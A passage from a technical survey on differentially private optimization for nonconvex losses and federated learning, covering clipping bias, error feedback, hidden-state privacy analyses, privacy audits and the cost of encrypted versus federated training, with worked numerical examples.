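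F(θ) = Σ (θⱼ² − 1)² + (Σ aⱼθⱼ)².

This loss is zero only if every θⱼ is −1 or 1 and the signs split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 3, 1, 2, the point (1, −1, −1) has zero loss because 3 = 1 + 2. A method that always found the global minimum would therefore solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time.

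This hardness exists even without privacy. Lowy and colleagues attribute the general result to Murty and Kabadi (1985) and give it as one reason for studying stationary points instead. They also note that it is a worst-case result. In some important nonconvex problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a table of film ratings, every second-order stationary point is a global minimum.

### The cost of privacy when computing is free

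To isolate the effect of privacy, suppose the hospitals have unlimited computing power. They can then use the exponential mechanism, which picks a model at random, with higher probability for models with lower loss.

In the previous section's example, each record has the loss (θ² − 1)² − zθ, where z is 1 or −1, so its loss is lower in the well near θ = z. We write s for the number of records with z = 1 minus the number with z = −1. If the hospitals consider only the points θ = 1 and θ = −1, the average loss is −s/N at θ = 1 and s/N at θ = −1. The mechanism picks each point with a probability proportional to exp(−εN·F(θ)/4), so the odds in favour of θ = 1 are e^(εs/2). Replacing one record changes s by at most 2 and the odds by at most a factor of e^ε, which gives differential privacy with δ = 0.

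At ε = 0.5, the mechanism picks the better well 99.3 per cent of the time when the lead is 20 votes, but only 62 per cent of the time when the lead is two votes. A mistake with a two-vote lead matters little, because with 50,000 records the loss in the wrong well is only 0.00008 higher.

*Private (Stochastic) Non-Convex Optimization Revisited* (Ganesh, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares what private methods can achieve with and without a limit on computing time. This is the paper whose second-order result Tao and colleagues corrected. The table gives the rates for excess risk, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The examples use 50,000 records, 122 parameters and ε = 0.5, with gradient norms of at most 1 and a search region of diameter 1.

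| Loss and computing time | Records at hand | Example | New records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, polynomial time | √d/(εN) | 0.0004 | 1/√N + √d/(εN) | 0.005 |
| Nonconvex, unlimited time | d/(εN) | 0.005 | √(d/N) + d/(εN) | 0.05 |
| Nonconvex, polynomial time | d/(ε ln N) | 23 | d/(ε ln N) | 23 |

The rates for unlimited time nearly match lower bounds that apply to every private method. The proof of these bounds treats the search for a minimum as a choice among many separate wells in the loss. A ball in d dimensions can hold exponentially many wells in d, and the records can determine the depth of each. Privately finding the deepest of k wells leads to an excess risk of order (ln k)/(εN), which becomes d/(εN) when ln k is proportional to d. Allowing a small positive δ does not improve this rate, although it reduces d to √d for convex losses. A convex loss can't have separate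 wells, because it is also low everywhere between two low points.

In the example, nonconvexity thus makes the error due to privacy about 11 times as large. For new records, most of the error comes from having only a sample of the population and would occur even without privacy. The main difficulty is computation, because the exponential mechanism would have to search a grid of about 10³¹⁹ points.

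The polynomial-time method of Ganesh and colleagues draws a model from a density proportional to exp(−b·F(θ)), with an added penalty on large parameters. A larger b concentrates the density where F is lowest and gives an excess risk of about d/b. But a sampler that moves in small random steps has to cross the hills between low regions of F, and a hill of height 1 takes on the order of e^b steps to cross. The running time therefore stays polynomial in N only if b grows no faster than in proportion to ln N. The method's privacy proof contains a similar exponential factor.

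The resulting bound of 23 is useless, since any two models in the region differ in loss by at most 1. Halving the bound would require squaring the number of records, from 50,000 to 2.5 billion. An earlier method by Di Wang, Changyou Chen and Jinhui Xu had ε² in place of ε in its bound and also required a smooth loss.

NP-hardness makes it unlikely that a fast method can reach the unlimited-time rate for every loss. It does not show that 1/ln N is the best rate a fast method can achieve. The only lower bound that Ganesh and colleagues list for fast methods is the one that holds even with unlimited time. They leave open which practical assumption, weaker than convexity, would give a better dependence on N.

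### Adding noise to a finished model

As the previous section showed, output perturbation on these voting records has to hide a shift of about 2 in the location of the minimum, however many records there are. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, this requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 15. Noise of that size can put θ at 15, where the loss is more than 50,000.

This is a failure of the technique, since the exponential mechanism handles the same records easily. The exponential mechanism compares the losses at fixed points. In this example, one record can change each loss by at most 2/N, however far apart the points are.

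Wang and colleagues considered objective perturbation equally hard to extend to nonconvex losses, because its sensitivity is difficult to compute. In the same year, *Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization* (Neel, Roth and colleagues, 2019) extended it to any bounded loss, if the parameters come from a discrete set and a solver finds the exact minimum.

In the voting example, their idea amounts to adding a random number to s and choosing the well by the sign of the result. One record changes s by at most 2, so the standard deviation is again 15, but this time out of 50,000 votes. The noise is therefore very unlikely to change the result unless the vote is close.

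The privacy proof for the general method shows that if a noise vector makes w the minimum for one dataset, shifting that vector slightly in the direction of w makes w the minimum for the neighbouring dataset. This shift must favour w over every other candidate. If the candidates were 1 and 3, a shift in the direction of 1 would favour 3 even more. Neel and colleagues therefore map all candidates to points of equal length in a space with one extra dimension. The closer together the candidates are, the more noise the method needs.

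For continuous parameters, the privacy proof does not require convexity, but the accuracy proof does. In a test on the Adult census data, the discrete method used an integer-programming solver to minimise the number of classification errors directly. This objective is nonconvex, but the resulting classifier was substantially more accurate than private logistic regression.

The remaining difficulty is computational, because exact minimisation is NP-hard in general and the basic privacy proof assumes that the solver always succeeds. Good solvers often do succeed on real data and can certify their answer. Neel, Roth and Wu had already shown how to make the privacy guarantee hold for such solvers even when they fail.

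Hospitals would more likely use ordinary gradient descent than an exact solver. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) studies a method that adds a random linear term to the loss once, runs gradient descent for a fixed number of steps and releases only the last model. The paper proves that this method is private without noise in the individual steps, but the proof requires strong convexity. It depends on working back from the released model to a single noise vector, as the classical proof does for the exact minimum.

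### Averaging finished models

If two hospitals train separately on the double well and end at −1 and 1, the average of their models is 0, where the loss is higher than anywhere else between the two. This can't happen with a convex loss, because the loss at the average of two models is never higher than the average of their losses.

More hospitals make the problem worse. If 100 hospitals' models each settle in one of the two wells at random, there is about a 96 per cent chance that their average lies between −0.2 and 0.2, where the loss is at least 0.92. Under secure aggregation the server receives only this average, so it can't detect that every hospital had found a perfect model.

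Starting from the same model helps if the hospitals have similar data. But suppose two hospitals have the losses (θ² − 1)² − 0.6θ and (θ² − 1)² + 0.6θ, and both start their models at θ = 0.1. The first model ends near 1.07 and the second near −1.07, so their average is again 0. The average of the two losses is the double well, and gradient descent on that joint loss would go from 0.1 to the minimum at 1.

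As in the convex case, gradient aggregation avoids this problem because the hospitals compute their gradients at the same θ and so follow the joint loss, whatever its shape. It also avoids the problem with output perturbation, because one record has little effect on the average gradient even when that record moves the minimum a long way. So neither problem limits private nonconvex learning in general.

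### When clipping reverses the gradient

Most of the accuracy theorems assume that no record's gradient is longer than some number G. The double well violates this assumption unless the search stays in a bounded region, since its slope at θ = 10 is already 3,960. In practice, hospitals clip the gradients, but the usual accuracy proof does not cover clipping.

Suppose three records have the gradients −1, −1 and 4. Their average is 2/3. Clipping at 1 reduces the last gradient to 1 and changes the average to −1/3, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

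This can happen in the double well. Let the three records have the loss (θ² − 1)² + cθ, with c = −5/3, −5/3 and 10/3. The extra terms cancel, so the average loss is the double well, and at θ = 1.075 the gradients are −1, −1 and 4. Gradient descent should move left to the minimum at 1, but clipping reduces the 4 to 1, so clipped gradient descent moves right. It stops at about 1.12, where the clipped gradients −0.5, −0.5 and 1 sum to zero. The loss there is 0.07, and the true gradient is 1.17. Taking more steps or adding more records in the same proportions would not help.

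Convex training can fail in the same way. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from Chen and colleagues (2020), in which two parties have the losses ½(θ − 3)² and ½(θ + 3)². The joint minimum is at θ = 0. With a clipping threshold of 1, the clipped gradients are −1 and 1 for every θ from −2 to 2, so they cancel and a model in this range never moves. At θ = 2, the excess risk is 2 even though both losses are strongly convex.

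In this example the parties clip their whole gradients, and the bias comes from the difference between their data. At the joint minimum their gradients are −3 and 3, but if both had the same data, the gradients would be zero and clipping would have no effect. Hospitals that clip each record's gradient can get this bias even if their populations are the same, because differences between patients can cause it.

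According to *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), analyses of private gradient descent often neglect the bias from clipping. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) includes it for a nonconvex loss. Its bound on the average squared gradient over T steps has a term proportional to 1/T and a term that never disappears, caused by clipping and noise. In *Balancing Utility and Privacy* (2025), the clipping bias makes the error bound larger for nonconvex losses than for convex ones.

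A higher threshold reduces the bias but requires proportionally more noise. Clipping has to happen before the gradients are added up, so secure aggregation can't undo it, but it does allow a higher threshold for the same noise. With 100 hospitals, the noise is ten times smaller than if each hospital protected its own gradient, so they could raise the threshold tenfold and have no more noise than without secure aggregation.

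### Error feedback

Error feedback can correct the bias without raising the threshold. Each party keeps an estimate of its own gradient. In every round, it clips the difference between its current gradient and this estimate, sends the result, and adds it to the estimate. The server updates the average of these estimates in the same way.

Suppose −1, −1 and 4 are now the gradients of three parties. If the model stays fixed and all estimates start at zero, a threshold of 1 gives the following values.

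| Round | Estimate of party A | Estimate of party B | Estimate of party C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 2/3 |

After four rounds the average is correct. In real training the model moves in the meantime, but if it moves slowly enough, the estimates catch up, and clipping then has no further effect.

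Sarit Khirirat and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as Clip21. They proved that it reaches a stationary point of a smooth nonconvex loss however much the parties' data differ. Their proof requires each party to use all its records in every round and add no privacy noise. Islamov and colleagues showed that the method can fail with random batches, even on a convex problem with two parameters. Sampling errors average to zero, but clipping can change that average. For example, clipping errors of −1, −1 and 2 at 1 changes their average from 0 to −1/3.

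Their own method, Clip21-SGD2M, adds two kinds of momentum. Each party averages its gradients over several rounds before it computes the difference, which evens out the sampling errors. The server multiplies each update by a small factor because the noise in the differences it adds to its estimate would otherwise build up.

The accuracy proof does not assume bounded gradients or similar data, but it does assume that large sampling errors are rare. With m parties that each add their own noise, the bound is of order √d/(ε√m). It holds only when this quantity is at least 1, so apart from constants the bound is never below 1. The bound also does not improve when each party has more records. The method clips a party's whole message, so a single record's influence does not shrink as the party's dataset grows.

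Islamov and colleagues note that the method also works with noise added to the average, in which case the noise would be smaller. Hospitals could use a secure sum for this, since the server needs only the sum of the clipped differences.

The 2025 result had already solved private error feedback in this form, although *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* still describes it as an open problem. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to groups in which fewer than half of the parties are malicious. A secure sum is not enough in that setting, as with the trimmed mean in the previous section.

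### Can the rate improve further?

Even with bounded gradients and no clipping, the best efficient methods guarantee only a gradient length of order x^(2/3), where x = √d/(εN), while the lower bound is x. Arora and colleagues gave an informal argument for why methods based on noisy gradients have difficulty doing better.

Suppose a method makes T queries to the data, each for a gradient or for the change in the gradient between two models. To keep the total privacy loss at ε, each query can contribute only about ε/√T. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error in a gradient is then at least Gx√T, and the error in a change is at least βx√T per unit of distance between the models. Here G bounds the length of a record's gradient and β is the smoothness.

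A 2019 result by Yossi Arjevani and colleagues limits what any method can do with inexact answers, whether or not privacy is the reason for the errors. If the errors are τ₁ for gradients and τ₂ for changes, the final gradient length is in the worst case at least of order

(Kτ₁τ₂/T)^(1/3) + τ₁/√T,

where K is again the excess loss at the start. Inserting the two privacy errors gives

(KGβ)^(1/3) · x^(2/3) + Gx.

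Asking more questions gives the method more information but makes each answer less accurate. These two effects cancel, so the rate doesn't depend on the number of questions. It is the same rate that Arora and colleagues' algorithm achieves.

They stress that this is not a universal lower bound. A method might exploit the Gaussian distribution of privacy noise, whereas the 2019 result allows for worst-case error. It might also use additional properties of the loss or avoid noisy gradients.

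Avoiding noisy gradients is hard because the known alternatives rely on the stability of gradient descent on convex losses. On the double well, which is nonconvex, gradient descent moves models that start at −0.01 and 0.01 to −1 and 1, a hundred times as far apart. This instability also matters when the hospitals keep the intermediate models secret.

The 2019 result also requires the number of parameters, d, to be at least of order 1/α⁴, where α is the final gradient length. If all constants are 1 and α = x^(2/3), d must be at least (εN)^(8/7). For a million records and ε = 1, the argument therefore applies only to models with more than about seven million parameters.

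The warm start of Lowy and colleagues is consistent with this argument. It helps only when d is less than εN (one million in this example). It reduces K with the exponential mechanism, which compares the losses of whole models instead of using gradients. That search takes exponential time, so no efficient method has yet improved on x^(2/3) for general nonconvex losses.

Lowy and colleagues doubt that a better warm start would help further, since the exponential mechanism is already nearly optimal for excess risk. The lower bound behind this view uses a nonsmooth loss, but they expect it to hold for smooth losses too. A further improvement may therefore need a fundamentally different algorithm.

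Even with unlimited computation, the best known guarantees do not match the lower bound, and *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (2025) still lists the optimal rate for nonconvex losses as unknown.

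## Does hiding the intermediate models strengthen the privacy guarantee?

The accounting so far counts the privacy loss from every training step as if someone published each noisy gradient. This is realistic for federated training, where the hospitals see every intermediate model. If they instead ran all of the training inside a secure computation and revealed only the final model, the same noise might give a smaller ε. Attempts to prove this are called hidden-state analyses because they assume that the intermediate models stay secret.

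The question also matters for ordinary federated training. If the hospitals keep the intermediate models to themselves, the public sees only the final model, so the privacy guarantee against the public may be stronger than the one against the other hospitals.

### How later noise hides an early difference

Suppose changing one record has left the models from two training runs a distance of 1 apart, and both runs use the same records from then on. Each later step moves both models along the gradient and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows, for three shapes of the loss, what an observer of a single later model could learn.

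| Shape of the loss | Gap after 25 steps | Accumulated noise | ρ after 1 step | ρ after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: steps leave distances unchanged | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Bowl: each step shrinks distances by 10 per cent | 0.07 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.0005 |
| Hilltop: each step stretches distances by 20 per cent | 95 | 144 | 0.7 | 0.22 |

As the noise builds up, the gap stays the same on the flat loss and shrinks in the bowl. On the hilltop, the gap grows almost as fast as the noise, and ρ never falls below 0.22, however many steps follow.

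On a smooth convex loss, a gradient step never moves two models further apart if the step size is at most 2/β, where β is the smoothness. The worst case is therefore a flat loss, which leaves the gap between the models unchanged. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* that after T noisy steps on smooth convex losses, the privacy loss from an initial gap s is at most ρ = s²/(2Tσ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the model.

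The proof removes the gap in small portions, using the noise of a different step to hide each one. Hiding a gap of 1 in one step gives ρ = 1/2, while hiding 1/25 of it in each of 25 steps gives a total of ρ = 25 · (1/25)²/2 = 0.02, as in the table.

Feldman and colleagues applied this to a single pass through the data with one record per step. If σ now denotes the noise added to each gradient, the record used at step t has

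ρ = 2G²/(σ²(N + 1 − t)),

where G bounds the length of a record's gradient. With 50,000 records, the first record's ρ is 50,000 times smaller than the last one's. The order of the records can be public, whereas the usual proofs for random batches require the choice of records to be secret.

The hospitals could use this by finishing the pass with public records, which need no protection. If the last 100 records are public, at least 100 further noise additions protect every private record, so the hospitals can add about one-tenth as much noise at each step. But the intermediate models must stay secret until the pass ends, which, as Feldman and colleagues note, rules out the usual form of federated learning.

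### A bound that stops growing

With several passes, adding up the cost of each pass gives a total that again grows without limit. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, avoided this for losses that are smooth and λ-strongly convex. They assumed that training uses all records at every step, starts from a random model and has a step size η below 1/β. Let ρ₀ be the cost of one step under ordinary accounting. After T steps, the final model has

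ρ = ρ₀ · (4/(λη)) · (1 − e^(−ληT/2)).

The total privacy loss therefore never exceeds what is ordinarily counted for 4/(λη) steps. Chourasia and colleagues showed that, for a quadratic loss function, the true privacy loss is at least a quarter of their bound, so a better proof could lower the general bound by at most a factor of four.

Most training uses batches, for which the same formula gives a poor bound. For batches of 500 out of 50,000 records, the limit on ρ would be 10,000 times as high. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, Ye and Shokri (2022) obtained a much better bound by separating the steps that use the changed record from those that don't. Steps that use the record add to the privacy loss, while the others reduce it because their noise hides some of the existing difference. The proof still requires a smooth, strongly convex loss.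 Ye and Shokri add that ordinary accounting is good enough when training converges quickly.

Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the need for strong convexity. They assume a smooth convex loss and a convex search region of diameter R, and move the model back into the region whenever a step takes it outside. However long training has lasted, two runs can't be more than R apart, so the proof ignores everything before the last few steps. It uses part of the noise in those steps to hide the gap of up to R and the rest to hide the changed record's continuing influence. Including more steps makes the gap cheaper to hide but leaves more of the record's influence to pay for. With the best choice and all records at every step, the bound is about

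ρ = ρ₀ · min(T, 2RN/(ηG)).

Altschuler and Talwar also proved that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. In their example, one run is a random walk inside an interval, and the other is the same walk with a slight drift to the right. Once the drift has had time to carry the second walk across the interval, further steps barely make the two easier to tell apart.

The next table compares these results for the hospitals' logistic regression, with N = 50,000, G = 1, λ = 0.001, η = 2 and R = 10. The noise is set so that ordinary accounting gives ε = 1 after 1,000 steps, with δ = 10⁻⁶. Ordinary accounting remains valid when the models are secret, so each entry is the smaller of the two bounds.

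| Steps | ε, ordinary accounting | ε, hidden models, convex | ε, hidden models, strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 49 | 31 | 1.4 |
| 10,000,000 | 273 | 31 | 1.4 |

Hiding the intermediate models strengthens the guarantee only after about 1,600 steps in the strongly convex case and 500,000 in the convex case. Even with the largest step size that Chourasia and colleagues' theorem allows, just under 4, it helps only after about 800 steps. If the hospitals train for a few hundred steps with all their records, keeping the whole computation secret does not improve the guarantee these theorems provide.

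The convex result is more useful with small batches because the number of steps before the bound levels off hardly depends on the batch size. Training with batches of 100 records therefore reaches that point in 500 times fewer passes through the data.

Hidden-state analysis also improves the accuracy theorem for strongly convex losses. Chourasia and colleagues' excess-risk bound has the same form as Jayaraman and colleagues' but lacks the factor ln²(mn). With constants included, however, the bound is still about 14 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, far above the loss of an untrained model, and it requires 1.5 million steps.

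For general convex losses, the excess-risk bound derived earlier applies to the average of all the models produced during training, but Altschuler and Talwar's privacy bound covers only the last model. They point out that when training goes through the batches in a fixed order, the average is provably less private than the last model.

### A loss that defeats the analysis

The hilltop example suggests that the argument fails for nonconvex losses. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) shows that for some losses no other argument can replace it, by constructing a loss for which the final model reveals as much as all the intermediate models together.

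Suppose an observer sees every noisy gradient and wants to know whether a certain record was in the data. The best test divides each gradient's likelihood with the record by its likelihood without it, takes the logarithm, and adds up the results over all steps. Annamalai designed the loss so that gradient descent calculates this sum and stores it in the higher digits of θ.

For example, let θ be 371.4. Rounding to the nearest ten splits it into 370, which represents accumulated evidence of 0.37, and 1.4, which is the latest noisy gradient. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the record would shift the gradient from 0 to 1, the log-likelihood ratio is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The next step removes the 1.4, adds 900 and adds a new noisy gradient, so θ becomes 1,270 plus a small number. The observer can read the total evidence from the final model.

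Clipping does not prevent this, because the loss spreads the change of 900 over all the records, so each record's gradient stays tiny. In Annamalai's experiment, one dataset contained ten billion zeros and the other the same zeros plus a single 1.

The experiment was an audit, which runs an attack many times and infers ε from how often the attack succeeds. For example, if an attacker detects a record in 30 per cent of cases with false alarms in 1 per cent, ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.01) ≈ 3.4, provided δ is negligible. Annamalai trained 5,000 models on each dataset and compared the attacker's error rates at every possible threshold with the rates that theory predicts when all the models are public.

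The ε estimated by auditing the final model matched the target almost exactly for targets of 1, 2, 4 and 10, both with 100 steps that each used a tenth of the data and with 1,024 steps that each used a hundredth. Some estimates were slightly above the target, which the true ε cannot exceed, but the difference was within the sampling error.

Clipping gives the same privacy guarantee for every loss, and this counterexample proves that hiding the intermediate models can't improve a guarantee that must hold for every loss. We can infer little from it about the losses used in practice, and Annamalai leaves open whether the final model can reveal as much with an ordinary loss.

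### Nonconvex losses with extra assumptions

The gradient of Annamalai's loss jumps when θ passes 375, because the rounding switches from 370 to 380. Theorems that assume the gradient has no such jumps can therefore hold for other nonconvex losses without contradicting the counterexample.

In *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023), Shahab Asoodeh and Mario Diaz gave what they describe as the first bound on privacy loss in a nonconvex setting that stops growing as training continues. Their proof relies on a bounded search region. Two runs can't be further apart than the region's diameter, so the noise added at each step makes their distributions overlap to some extent. But the result depends heavily on random batches. When training uses all records at every step, the bound is no better than a naive one that relies on the noise of a single step to hide the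 region's whole diameter.

*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) improves on the naive bound even without random batches. For a β-smooth loss, one gradient step can increase the distance between two models by a factor of at most c = 1 + ηβ. The proof again divides this gap among many steps, but assigns most of it to the early ones, before it has had time to grow. If c = 1.01, the noise from all the later steps, however many there are, hides the gap only about as well as 50 steps of noise would on a flat loss, a limit that does not apply to convex losses.

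This makes the nonconvex bound far weaker. For a nonconvex loss with the same β = 1/4 as logistic regression and the other values from the table, the bound would improve on ordinary accounting only after about 20 billion steps, compared with 500,000 for a convex loss. It tends to be weaker still for neural networks because, as Chien and Li note, treating all the weights as a single vector makes constants such as β large.

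Their most general theorem replaces smoothness with a weaker condition, a Hölder continuous gradient. It requires that for some L and some power p between 0 and 1,

‖∇ℓ(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖^p.

The gradient may then change steeply but can't jump. For example, the gradient θ^(1/3) is infinitely steep at zero and still satisfies the condition. A steep but continuous version of Annamalai's loss could also satisfy it, but only with an L so large that the theorem would give almost no guarantee.

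*Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-sampled DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses* (2024), by Weiwei Kong and Mónica Ribero, studies training that goes through the batches in a fixed order, and uses a different condition to limit how nonconvex the loss is. Chien and Li's bound is tighter under the same assumptions. According to Chien and Li, Kong and Ribero also proved that a clipped gradient step can increase distances only by a limited factor. This matters because clipping can turn the gradients of a convex loss into ones that no convex loss has, and then Altschuler and Talwar's theorem does not apply.

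Later work has not closed the gap. For smooth nonconvex losses, *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) proves a bound that stops growing but is proportional to R², whereas the convex bound is proportional to R. The nonconvex bound's main term is the privacy loss from hiding a distance of (1 + ηβ)R with only part of a single step's noise, so the bound is close to the naive one. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) extends hidden-state analysis to methods that estimate gradients from loss values.

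### What audits of neural networks show

Audits of ordinary neural networks, which Annamalai reviews, suggest that the final model often reveals less than the theory allows. In 2019 Bargav Jayaraman and David Evans found a large gap between the leakage they measured and the theoretical limit. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues narrowed it in 2020 by planting specially designed records in the data and starting every run from the same model. In 2021 Milad Nasr and colleagues reached the limit with worst-case datasets, but only when the attacker could see the intermediate models. Several audits of final models between 2022 and 2024 fell short of the limit.

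In 2024, however, two groups found that leakage from the final model came close to the limit when training used all records at every step. Some of the gap in the other audits may therefore be due to random batches, which are harder to attack through a single model. Using all records is also the simplest way for the hospitals to avoid the problems with batch sampling described earlier, so they shouldn't count on hiding the intermediate models to reduce their ε.

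An audit shows what one attack achieved on one pair of datasets, while the guarantee has to hold for every attack and every pair, so an estimate below the proven ε does not show that the true ε is smaller. Jagielski and colleagues obtained higher estimates than their predecessors just by using stronger attacks. The number of runs also limits what an audit can show. If an attacker detects the record every time and raises no false alarms in 5,000 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be 0.06 per cent, so this simple test can't establish an ε above about 7.4.

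A theorem that lets the hospitals add less noise would need to cover losses like those of real networks. Many networks use the function max(0, x), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so their gradients can violate even the Hölder condition. The theorem would also need to account for clipping and random batches, and give a benefit within the few hundred or thousand steps that training takes. Chien and Li suggest analysing each layer separately, or using constants that depend on how far apart the two models are.

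The main theorem of Chourasia and colleagues is another possible starting point because it doesn't assume convexity. It assumes that the model's distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality throughout training, which roughly means that the probability is not concentrated in separate regions with almost none in between. Strong convexity guarantees this, but the inequality may also hold for some nonconvex losses. For the double well, it holds only very weakly when the noise is small, because the runs collect in two wells and hardly ever cross the hill between them. If one record can influence which well a run enters, later noise does little to hide that influence.

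## How well do these methods work on neural networks?

Clipping and noise give a neural network the same proved privacy guarantee as logistic regression, but the proved guarantees for its accuracy are too weak to be useful, so researchers have to measure it. They have done so in three settings: a few organisations with thousands of records each, companies that train on millions of phones, and single trainers who hold all the data. Noise does less harm when there is more data, so a good result with ten million phones is little evidence that 100 hospitals would get one too.

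### Federated training against encrypted training

Capano and colleagues compared federated training with training entirely on encrypted data, in which the clients split their records into secret shares and two servers train the model on those shares. The clients can disconnect once they have sent the shares, whereas in federated training they have to send one protected number per parameter in every round.

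The test network had three layers and fewer than 100,000 parameters. The timings come from ordinary cloud machines in Frankfurt, connected at about 1 gigabit per second with a delay of 28 milliseconds.

| Seconds per training step | Federated, 100 clients | Encrypted, two servers |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy, images processed together | 0.19 | 6.5 |
| No differential privacy, one image at a time | 0.22 | 628 |
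| Differential privacy with noise shares | 0.25 | 1,237 |
| Part of the private step spent on clipping | 9 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Part of the private step spent on aggregation | about 75 per cent | none |

Without differential privacy, encrypted training is 34 times slower than federated training, and with it, almost 5,000 times slower. The factor of ten mentioned earlier comes from the survey's introduction, and these timings don't support it. Clipping is the main reason for the slowdown, because it needs a separate gradient for every image and then a comparison and an inverse square root, which are slow to compute on encrypted numbers. Shortcuts avoid most of this work on unencrypted data, but Capano and colleagues found no equivalent for encrypted data.

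The ratios are approximate because each federated client processed 60 images per step, while the two servers processed 500 in total. At these speeds, one pass through 60,000 images would take 41 hours on encrypted data, and ten federated rounds covering the same number of images would take 2.5 seconds.

The survey measures data traffic only for drawing noise. When three semi-honest servers jointly draw a pair of Gaussian values, each exchanges about 0.3 megabytes. With two servers and protection against a malicious one, this rises to 185 megabytes, nearly all of it for preparation that can be done in advance. The three servers took almost a hundred times as long between Frankfurt and California (74 megabits per second, with a delay of 288 milliseconds) as within Frankfurt. Encrypted training also requires many exchanges of messages, so distance would probably slow it down badly too.

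### Accuracy and the price of collusion

Encrypted training was more accurate. The next table gives the percentage of test images the network classified correctly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with δ = 10⁻⁵. Both datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would give 10 per cent.

| Training method | MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 8 |
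|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, noise added once | 95.6 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| Encrypted, noise allows for one colluding server out of two | 95.4 | 82.5 | 83.6 |
| Federated, noise added once | 87.1 | 78.0 | 82.7 |
| Federated, noise allows for 50 colluding clients out of 100 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.3 |
| Federated, noise allows for 99 colluding clients out of 100 | 15.2 | 13.1 | 59.2 |

Without differential privacy, a single trainer with all the data reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 86.0 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, while federated training reached 92.3 and 85.4 per cent. Compared with these baselines, differential privacy at ε = 1 lowers accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points for encrypted training and 5 to 7 for federated training, without accounting for collusion.

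Part of the accuracy lost in federated training comes from stopping early, after only 100 rounds of five local steps each. With one local step per round, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1 was about 60 per cent after 100 rounds and 81 per cent after 1,000. Accuracy also depended heavily on the clipping threshold. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 gave nearly the same result, but accuracy was about 65 points lower at 4, because of the extra noise, and at 0.01, because the updates became too small.

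Allowing for 99 colluders makes the noise ten times as large, which lowered accuracy by 72 points in the federated test on MNIST at ε = 1. The same increase lowered accuracy by only about 10 points in a simulation of encrypted training with 100 servers, also at ε = 1. In that simulation, a network with 6.6 million parameters learned to recognise handwritten letters and digits from about 800,000 images. Its accuracy hardly changed until the noise allowed for more than 90 colluding servers.

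The number of steps probably explains much of the difference. The simulation went through the data 300 times in batches of 836, or about 290,000 small steps. Random errors largely cancel over that many steps, but not over 100 rounds. Hospitals that want to allow for collusion should therefore expect long training runs, where the low overhead of federated steps is an advantage.

Most other published tests also use small networks. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) reproduces an overview of more than 70 studies of private federated learning. In the studies listed as combining client-level privacy with secure aggregation, the trained models were small image networks or logistic regressions.

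*Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* (2022) studies training on medical claims data held by two owners. Its method was the most accurate in a 2021 competition to predict the risk of a heart disease, but we can learn little from it about neural networks because it uses output perturbation, which is impractical for them.

### Google's keyboard

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that suggest the next word or rank possible corrections in Google's phone keyboard. Each is a small recurrent network with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. The populations ranged from about 0.8 to 16.6 million phones, depending on the language and country, and at least 6,500 phones took part in each training round.

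The guarantee covers everything a phone contributes, so it gives user-level privacy if each person has one phone. The models satisfy ρ-zCDP with ρ between 0.2 and 2. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a suitable value for populations of this size, the conversion formula gives ε between 4.5 and 15.6. An ε of 4.5 is a meaningful guarantee for all of a user's typing, but 15.6 is a weak worst-case guarantee.

In the 2023 paper on the keyboard, Google's server adds the noise, although Capano and colleagues present the keyboard as an example of clients sending masked and noisy updates. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation. Users of those two had to trust the server to add noise to the sum, but it could not see their individual updates. For the other models, users also had to trust the server with their updates. According to a later Google paper, the company's earlier training system also combined secure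 aggregation with distributed noise, but the paper gives no ε or δ for that combination.

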